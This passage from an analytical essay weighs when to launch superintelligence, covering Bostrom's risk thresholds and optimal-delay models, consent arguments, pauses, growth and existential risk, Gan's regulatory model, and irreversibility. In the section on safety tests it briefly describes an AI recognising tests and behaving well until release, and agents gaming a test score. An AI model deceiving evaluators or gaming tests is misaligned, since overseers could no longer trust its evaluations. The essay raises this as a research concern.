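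In his conclusions, Bostrom raises the tolerable risk further because a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, the acceptable probability of building such a system could be as high as 100%. But his simple model leaves out the possibility that survivors would live in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the acceptable probability would be 49%.

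### Counting people who do not exist yet

These thresholds depend on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist regardless of what is decided. An impersonal view also counts the value of lives that might never exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used the impersonal view to estimate what is lost when technology is delayed. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars and that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each. An advanced civilisation could then support 10²³ people at a time. By this estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

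Bostrom nonetheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay would lose a small part of the future while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

If humanity's future could last a billion years and every year has the same value, then reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years, or 1% of the total. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the figure could be higher. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion. Even if humanity could last only a million years, a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 10,000 years.

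Two assumptions behind the figure matter more than the lifespan of galaxies. One is that later years count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion. But at a constant rate of 1% a year, an endless future of equally good years is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year. The other is that waiting is safe. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of destroying itself in each year of delay, ten years of waiting would cancel the gain from that reduction.

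The difference between Bostrom's two papers therefore comes from their premises. In 2003, Bostrom had already said that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because that person has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper develops this part of the argument and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In his replies to readers, Bostrom said he was not claiming that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more complex view, and he thinks governments act more like people who hold it than like people who count all possible future lives equally.

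The person-affecting calculation leaves out future people because a delay of several years would change who meets whom and which children they conceive, so different people would be born. Nobody in a later generation could complain that the delay had made their life worse, because without it they would not have existed. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of existing people. The view also implies that the absence of later generations harms nobody, and many people would reject it for that implication alone.

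Neither view supports a permanent ban if superintelligence can eventually be made safe. On the impersonal view, giving up forever on a technology that humanity needs to reach its potential would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. The 97% figure therefore compares an immediate launch with a permanent ban, which few of his opponents recommend.

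Most people probably hold a mixture of the two views, which the simple model can accommodate. Suppose someone values the survival of humanity as much as V extra years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody launches superintelligence. The threshold is then 1,360 / (1,400 + V). If humanity's survival matters ten times as much to them as their own remaining 40 years, the threshold is still 76%. If it matters a hundred times as much, the threshold is 25%. But if they also discount future years by 3%, a fairly ordinary degree of impatience, caring ten times as much lowers the threshold to about 7%, which removes most of the case for taking a large risk.

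### What people want besides longer lives

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for measuring how well people's lives go and largely ignoring what they want. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to be baffled rather than to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, a planner who launched superintelligence for people's own good would be overruling them, which Häggström calls paternalism.

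Bostrom considers people's wishes for their families. An old woman might want superintelligence soon for her own sake but prefer to wait because her grandson has decades ahead of him, while the grandson might be able to wait but want it sooner so that she can live. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But his argument covers only relatives who already exist. Many parents also want their children to have children, and Häggström says his own concern for future generations falls outside the analysis.

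Readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed about how strong such concerns are. Some took falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that people care little about the distant future. Others pointed to rules on nuclear waste, which require planning for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such long-term measures than on benefits for people alive now. But this spending is weak evidence of how people feel about extinction, since someone can refuse to pay higher taxes for future generations and still be horrified by the thought that there will be none.

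Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out. If critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he states the restriction in both the title and the abstract. But in the abstract he also likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition without restricting the comparison in the same way, which is misleading for readers who care about humanity's survival.

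Bostrom's model creates a difficulty for Häggström's own position. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) had called future generations an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI risk, because AI already threatens people who are alive. But if life expectancy is all that counts, those same people may also have the most to gain from AI. An opponent then has to appeal to future generations, to people's other wishes or to their right to be asked, or else show that the risk is too high even for the people alive now.

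### Old and young, poor and comfortable

An average can also hide conflicts among existing people. If superintelligence gives people 1,400 years, someone with five years left breaks even at a risk of 99.6% and someone with 60 years left at 96%, so age hardly matters. If it adds only 20 years, the older person breaks even at 80% and the younger one at 25%. Age also matters more when waiting would make the launch safer, because older people are less likely than younger people to live long enough to benefit.

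Present quality of life has a similar effect. Suppose again that superintelligence adds 20 years to an expected 40. Someone whose life is already as good as it would be afterwards breaks even at 33%, while someone whose life is now only a quarter as good breaks even at 83%. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He means that it would serve their own interests, which may differ from what they say they want.

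He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. It favours an earlier launch, because poor people have less to lose and sick people have less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, whose members could arguably wait longer, but Bostrom argues that they still have fewer years left on average because their youth does not fully make up for their lower life expectancy.

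The prioritarian argument for speed is stronger if people with few years left count as worse off, and weaker if people who have already had long lives count as better off. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and only one dose exists. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived less so far.

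His results would change more under what he calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The extra years superintelligence could offer would then be worth little to the old, while an early launch could deprive the young of most of their lives, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have left, even in poor health, but it doesn't show how much they would value another thousand years.

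The prioritarian case also requires the benefits to reach the people it is meant to help. Bostrom assumes they will, and sets aside which countries and companies would gain most. If rich people got the new medicine first and everyone bore the risk, the poor might be better off waiting until they could be sure of getting it too.

### Asking everyone first

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge as it opens for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He grants that AI could bring far greater benefits than saving five minutes. But the taxi driver at least asks the passengers, while the heads of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. The nearest precedent he finds is the first nuclear test in July 1945. Physicists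 had studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely. In their report they called for further work, but the test went ahead.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström accepts that this rule does not carry over easily to a technology that affects everyone. If everyone had to agree, one person could stop a project, and most large projects would never happen. But people who can be outvoted may bear a risk they never agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his later critique of Bostrom's paper, which does not mention consent, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

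The blogger Nicholas Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people constantly put others at risk without asking. A driver may run someone over on the way to work, and a person with flu may pass it on in conversation. Decker concludes that the danger to others cannot settle the question by itself. His examples show that a rule against imposing any risk would forbid ordinary activities. But they involve tiny risks to a few people, and drivers follow traffic laws made by elected governments.

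Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to need anyone's permission, and says he would not object to a traffic manoeuvre that had a 10⁻³⁰ probability of killing him. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, by contrast, amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He is reluctant to set a firm limit by multiplying such a small probability by such a large loss. But he puts the danger from current AI development in double-digit percentages, so the probability there is not small enough to raise that problem.

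A worldwide vote would exclude young children and future generations, and healthy voters could outnumber the sick people who would gain most from an early launch. A rule that nobody may launch without majority consent also makes waiting the default, even though people who die waiting for a cure will not have consented to the delay.

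## Going faster, waiting and the total risk

Bostrom's 97% threshold applies to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If people can also launch it later, they have to decide when, because the launch may become safer while they wait. Bostrom's heart patient might accept a 17% risk of dying in surgery but still postpone the operation for a month if a better surgeon were on the way.

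Waiting exposes people to state risk, the danger that accumulates while a condition lasts. Disease, ageing and the existence of nuclear weapons create state risk. Launching superintelligence carries transition risk, the danger of moving to a new condition. A longer wait adds state risk but may reduce transition risk.

### When to stop waiting

Let p be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety work reduces p at a rate of k a year. Let m be the background hazard, here the yearly chance of dying while the launch is delayed. If the launch risk starts at p₀, the chance of surviving a wait of t years and then the launch is

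e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

Waiting slightly longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of k × p. It also costs m × (1 − p), which is the chance of dying during the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. Delay therefore pays while k × p is greater than m × (1 − p), or

p > m / (m + k).

In an illustrative case, the launch risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a mortality hazard of about 2.5% a year. The threshold is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.10), or 20%, and the launch risk falls to that level after about 9 years. Waiting that long raises the average person's chance of surviving past the launch from 50% to 64%.

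Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would ignore ordinary deaths and count only the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is 0.1%, which is an assumption and not an estimate, the threshold falls to about 1% and the wait lengthens to about 39 years. Humanity then has about a 95% chance of surviving the wait and the launch, compared with 79% if it launches after 9 years. But the average person alive today would have only a 37% chance of surviving the 39-year wait and the launch, compared with 50% if the launch were immediate.

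The same rule gives different dates for different people. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year has a threshold of 50% and should want an immediate launch, while someone with a 1% chance should want to wait about 17 years. These figures hold each person's mortality constant, although it rises with age.

Damon Binder published a model of this kind in 2021. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, in Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the same condition as above, since the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p, is then growing by a fraction m each year. Under the model, a government could also launch too early for everyone else. If it puts its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%, perhaps because it fears a nuclear war, the best time for it to launch is when the risk falls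 to 9%, long before the risk reaches the 1% that would be best for humanity.

If safety never improves, k is zero and the threshold is 100%. Under the simple rule, any launch with some chance of success is then better than waiting, because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone. This conclusion is too strong because the rule gives no value to the years people live before the launch. A species with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% would last 1,000 years on average, and most people would not give up those years for a tiny chance of a safe launch.

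The forum post *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives a simpler test. Delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of other existential risks, and to increase it otherwise. But even when the AI risk is comparatively high, delay helps only if that risk falls during the wait.

### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom counts the years people live before the launch and keeps the lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years from his simplest model. If m₀ and m₁ are again the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the launch risk falls, the best delay is

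t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the result is negative, he recommends launching immediately. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of about 19%. The same assumptions about lifespan produced his 97% threshold, so the tolerable risk is much lower once people can wait for a safer launch.

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives delays for many combinations of assumptions. This table shows the delays for a starting risk of 50%. The last column uses Bostrom's curve on which additional years gradually lose value.

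| Yearly fall in launch risk | No discounting | Future discounted by 3% a year | 3% discount, life twice as good after launch | Same, with extra years losing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
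| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 12 months | 12 months | 11 months | 11 months |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, a year's delay cuts it from 50% to 49.5%, while about 2.5% of people die during the wait. If it falls by 90% a year, it drops to about 1% in less than two years, and waiting longer reduces it little further. The optimal wait is longest when safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

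People who launch early because safety progress is very fast face a risk of about 1%. Those who launch early because it is very slow face a risk of 50%, since waiting offers them nothing better in Bostrom's model. A risk-focused reader could reasonably respond to slow progress by trying to speed up safety research, whose pace the model treats as fixed.

Discounting lengthens the wait because it removes most of the value of the extra centuries of life. The 142-year delay is almost the same as never launching, since nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then. But if the launch would also make life much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

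The benefits of superintelligence justify launching it immediately only up to a certain level of risk. As the value of life after a successful launch grows without limit, the highest risk at which Bostrom would launch immediately approaches (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. If the launch risk falls by a tenth each year and people discount the future by 3%, this limit is 34%. Above it, people should wait even if the benefits are infinite, because waiting improves their chance of getting them. Accelerationists who point to enormous benefits therefore have a strong argument for building the technology eventually, but those benefits alone don't show that people should build it as fast as possible.

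### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom thinks safety progress would be uneven, rather than reducing the launch risk at the steady rate assumed so far. Researchers can study only weaker systems until they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" then, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that, progress would slow as researchers ran out of easier problems.

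The waiting rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the launch risk is 15% when AGI first becomes available. If safety work reduces it at only 10% a year, the threshold for someone with average mortality is 20%, so they should launch. If the rate jumps to 200% a year, the threshold drops to about 1%, so they should wait. Six months at that rate reduces the risk to about 5.5%. If progress then slows to 10% a year, the threshold returns to 20% and the pause should end.

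Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, in which AGI is available immediately or after 5, 10 or 20 years. Where the windfall is large, the best pause is often months or a few years. He then lets the decision-maker shorten the period before AGI as well, and summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many cases the best launch date is earlier than the default, and in some it is best both to reach AGI sooner and to pause once it exists.

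The advice depends on two assumptions that may not be true. One is that the windfall will come, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. Amodei makes a similar claim about current models, while Mowshowitz doubts that success with present systems would carry over to superintelligence. The other is that someone can pause at the right moment. Bostrom himself says that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and *Pacing the Frontier* says that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. A society that hurries towards AGI and then finds that it can't stop has lost time for safety research without getting the pause meant to make up for it.

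The background risk of death could also change. Weaker AI systems might help people make biological weapons or start a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. When Bostrom doubles mortality from the moment AGI becomes available, the best pauses become only modestly shorter. An advance in ordinary medicine would make waiting safer. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, 50 years of safety work would expose them to the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

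### What safety tests add

Safety work can make a system less dangerous and also show people how dangerous it already is. Bostrom therefore models tests separately. His decision-maker considers seven values for the initial launch risk equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

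The seven values average 50%. If the system took a test before any safety work, a pass would lower the average to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. However, Bostrom notes that such tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are better at identifying clearly terrible systems.

With tests available, the decision-maker can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a date in advance. In most of Bostrom's cases, this leads to a launch within a year or two of AGI, with longer waits for systems that start out very dangerous. Tests improve the expected outcome in his model, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

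This result assumes that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail a test. An AI that could recognise a test and behave well until its release would pass, and a series of passes would make people more confident without making them safer. The Hugging Face attack, which agents carried out to raise a test score, is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

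### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom's models assume a single person can set the launch date, but he warns that real attempts to slow AI could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may achieve little and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. Regulation may add paperwork without improving safety. Development may move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security may move it into the military, with less public oversight.

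A pause could also make the eventual transition more abrupt. If companies stop training new models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they could advance very quickly once the pause ends. Specialists call this unused capacity an overhang. Society would also have less experience with intermediate systems.

Another danger is that a temporary pause never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Even if nobody changes their mind, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference may have replaced them.

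These problems depend on who organises the pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and military control. An international ban with strict enforcement could close the gaps between countries, but it could also become permanent or require an oppressive system of control. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the main data centres are idle.

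Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these failures are, and he acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could bring more money and attention to safety. His list shows that a pause needs careful design, but not that racing ahead is safer, because he doesn't also list the ways haste could go wrong.

### Getting past the danger faster

Bostrom and Binder ask when to take one dangerous step. Economists have also asked how the general speed of technological progress affects the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that faster progress can lower the total risk even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

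They begin with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, A. Some levels are dangerous, perhaps because people know how to make a weapon but not how to defend against it. If δ(A) is the yearly hazard at level A, the cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazards over all future years, and humanity's chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). The sum over time can be rewritten as a sum over levels of technology:

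X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress. Dividing by it gives the time spent at each level, so doubling the speed halves the risk that accumulates there. Suppose humanity takes 50 years to get through a range of technologies that carries a 1% yearly risk. The chance of surviving it is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance of survival rises to 78%.

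In this model, permanent stagnation would end in extinction, because even a small risk eventually kills everyone if it stays constant. A temporary acceleration cannot raise the total risk, although the yearly risk may rise at first because dangerous technologies arrive sooner. It does not lower the total risk either if later technologies are so dangerous that extinction is certain anyway. People who care mainly about the near future may therefore have a reason to slow progress, while those who care about humanity's long-term survival may have a reason to speed it up.

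Wealth gives a further reason for speed. Extra consumption matters less to richer people, so they are willing to give up more of it for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that with good policy, the hazard can rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes society rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In a December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival, so there is no tradeoff between risk and reward.

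Their own counterexample shows how much depends on policy. In it, the hazard is technology multiplied by a policy factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the policy factor falls too slowly to keep the cumulative risk finite, and humanity certainly dies out.

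Much of the dispute over pacing AI depends on where protection comes from. If it comes from technology and wealth, speeding up both brings safety sooner. If it comes from research, testing and laws that take a fixed number of years, speeding up only the technology leaves less protection at each level of technology. Amodei assumes the second when he argues for an extra year or two. In the abstract of a 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all kinds of technology together. Their result therefore gives little support to an AI race that speeds up capabilities more than safety.

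### When speed itself is dangerous

The result can also reverse when the danger comes from making new technology instead of having it. A laboratory may release a virus during an experiment, or a company may build an AI that causes immediate harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk with a hazard of (dA/dt)^ζ × f(A), where f(A) is the danger of discoveries at each level and ζ measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. The same change of variables gives

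X = ∫ (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) × f(A) dA.

If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. In this case, each discovery carries the same risk however quickly people reach it. If ζ is greater than 1, the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, so faster progress increases the total risk. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. In the earlier example, the chance of survival would fall from 78% to 61%, the exact opposite of what happened with state risk.

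A value of ζ above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than when run one after another. This is plausible for AI if developers need time to understand one system before building the next, but nobody has measured ζ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that even when ζ is above 1, faster progress could lower total risk by making people spend more on safety.

Real technologies probably carry both kinds of danger, so the safest speed may lie between stopping and going as fast as possible. Suppose that at today's speed, getting through some range of technology adds 1 unit of state risk and 4 units of transition risk, with ζ = 2. At half that speed, each risk is 2 units, so the total falls from 5 to 4. Slowing further, to a quarter of today's speed, raises state risk to 4 units and lowers transition risk to 1, which brings the total back to 5.

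### When nobody knows how well safety work will go

All these calculations depend on how quickly safety work reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines what regulators can promise when they do not know this. Gan considers a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe together with a deadline for each stage of AI development. The deadline represents the lead over a rival country. A low ceiling may require years of safety research, which a short deadline may not allow.

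Gan bases his main example on judgments by the AI Futures Project. The example covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the probability that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

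Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. To reach the ceiling, safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, and companies devote all their computing power to it, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months, which fits into 30 months. But if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

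Companies also need computing power to develop the final model, so meeting that minimum isn't enough. Gan examines a policy in which they spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so they need an eighth of it for that path instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety work. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first 30 months. Gan does not know whether any policy would work if safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed.

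In Gan's example, the best time to pause is at the start, while Bostrom advises pausing late. They disagree less than this suggests, because Gan starts with an AI that can already automate software engineering, and his result does not support pausing with much weaker systems. A 12-month pause at the start, in which companies move computing power from capability research to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing early works best because researchers can use what they learn to make every later model safer. But if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge becomes useless along the way, the best pause starts after about nine months. It leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

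If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk of catastrophe. One proposal would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving little for new capabilities. Gan finds that such a rule would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would remain in use for longer at each stage. Requiring companies to do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points. An early pause could still reduce the risk by about 5 points, since companies would have more computing power afterwards and would get through the dangerous stages faster. But because of the overhang problem, that benefit disappears if the danger rises steeply enough with speed.

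Regulators who do not know how productive safety research is can fix how companies divide their computing power, but then they know only how long development will take, not how dangerous it will be. They can instead set a ceiling on danger, in which case the delay depends on how well the research goes. In Gan's example, the ceiling delays development by 12 months under his central assumption, by 25 months if research is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

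Gan stresses that his numbers are based on judgment rather than measurement. He also assumes that assessors can measure the monthly hazard and that the danger ends once the final model exists. If the danger continued afterwards, his risk figures would be too low. A hazard that stayed at the permitted ceiling for all 30 months would still add up to a 77% probability of catastrophe.

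## Harm that cannot be undone and learning by trial

Bostrom and Gan assume that researchers can learn about a technology's dangers before its final launch. But people learn about most technologies' dangers through use. Suppose a company sells a kettle whose handle cracks after a few months. Some customers burn their hands and complain, the company recalls the kettle, and its engineers design a better handle. Society can tolerate errors like this because people notice the failure, survive it and can correct it. Andreessen's confidence in change at the margin relies on this process.

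### When a failure ends the trials

The ruin argument is that trial and error cannot be trusted with some technologies. It runs as follows:

1. Some harms end the series of trials. If everyone dies, nobody can study the mistake and try again.
2. Later gains cannot repay such a harm, because nobody is left to receive them.
3. The average outcome therefore misleads anyone who has to live through the trials one after another.

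If 100 people each try something once that carries a 1% chance of ruin, meaning total and permanent loss, about one of them loses everything, and the other 99 carry on and learn from the failure. If one society tries it 100 times, its chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If each trial also makes the survivors 5% richer, average wealth, counting ruin as zero, grows by about 4% per trial and reaches 48 times its starting level after 100 trials. But no society has this average wealth. Each has a 37% chance of being about 130 times as rich as at the start and a 63% chance of having nothing. After 1,000 trials the average is extremely high, but the chance of surviving is about 1 in 23,000.

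The average in the third step misleads because it measures wealth and looks at one trial at a time. Jones's planner also works with averages, but it counts extinction as the loss of all later years and values each further gain in wealth less than the last, so its calculation already accounts for ruin. The argument is therefore a good reason not to judge each gamble separately, as harsimony also warned, but it doesn't refute the use of expected value in general.

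The risk writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors build a rule on this argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). They say that if people suspect an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and its proposers must supply the evidence. They limit the rule to ruin problems, in which a whole system could fail, because applying it to every risk would lead to paralysis.

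This limit answers the complaint that precaution would forbid everything, but it moves the dispute to what counts as a ruin problem. Farmers can stop growing a genetically modified crop if it makes people ill, but nobody can remove its genes once they have spread through wild plants around the world. Two people who accept the rule could still disagree about the crop because they differ on which of these harms is possible. The rule is also easy to trigger and hard to satisfy, since someone can suspect almost any powerful technology of some global harm, and it is hard to be nearly certain that a new technology is safe without using it.

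Another objection is that doing nothing can also lead to ruin. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, even a small yearly risk eventually kills everyone if it never falls. The ruin argument therefore counts against every policy that leaves a lasting risk in place, including never trying anything new.

The risk can also change from one trial to the next. If the first trial carries a 1% risk and each success halves the risk of the next trial, the chance of surviving them all stays above 98%, however many trials there are. The chance of survival therefore depends a lot on whether people learn enough from each trial to make the next one safer.

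### The value of keeping a choice open

Some harms are permanent without killing everyone. Economists first studied these in decisions about wild land, which people can develop later but cannot easily restore. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced what economists call quasi-option value. It is a form of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more.

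Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. Building now brings a benefit of 10 in the first decade. After that, the dam has a 60% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a loss of 80, because the valley may turn out to contain something valuable. These later outcomes average 28, so building now appears better, since it is worth 38 and building in ten years is worth 28.

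But suppose that ten years of research would show which outcome to expect. The government could then wait and build only if the news is good. Waiting would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is 22 more than building immediately. The option value is 32, the difference between waiting with research (60) and waiting without it (28). This equals the 40% chance of avoiding a loss of 80 (0.4 × 80).

Option value is a reason to wait, but other reasons can outweigh it. If the dam's benefits in the first decade were 40 instead of 10, building now would be worth 68 and would be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

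Fisher and Hanemann also point out that the result depends on where the information comes from. The government can get some information through research, without building anything, but if only building can provide it, the case for building something is stronger. For example, drilling a few wells off the Californian coast shows whether there is enough oil to sell, whereas biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann think cases where research is enough are often the more relevant ones. Where people do have to build in order to learn, they add, it matters how much they have to build, because a large project is unnecessary if a small one reveals everything.

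### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which information about a new technology's harms comes only with time. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, sectors that use the new technology want to go back to the old one, but some cannot. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of AI chatbots even if it became clear that the chatbots harm learning.

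In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the expected harm. At the start, a sector that switches has a 1% yearly chance (20% × 5%) of being hit by a disaster. Half of the sectors could not switch back, so the yearly chance of getting stuck with a harmful technology is 0.5%. A stuck sector permanently suffers damage of one to five times its output. The sectors that would do the least damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until a disaster has become very unlikely.

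If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, every sector should have switched to the new one after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the full switch should take almost 60. A technology that improves faster should therefore be rolled out more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement increases the potential damage. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it.

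The effect takes time to appear. By their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower-improving one after about 18. Adoption of the faster-improving one should fall behind only after about 22 years. The effect also depends on large damages. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the value of the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

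Nobody has measured most of these numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms, and the 50% chance of getting stuck is their own assumption. Their argument about companies depends less on the exact figures. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the most dangerous uses may come first. A social media platform, for example, could profit from disinformation even if it was disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxing risky uses, or temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

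Their case for waiting assumes that a disaster comes to light at the same time whether every sector uses the technology or none does, which they call a simplification. In the model, a society that had adopted nothing would still find out about the danger and would suffer no damage.

### Learning by doing

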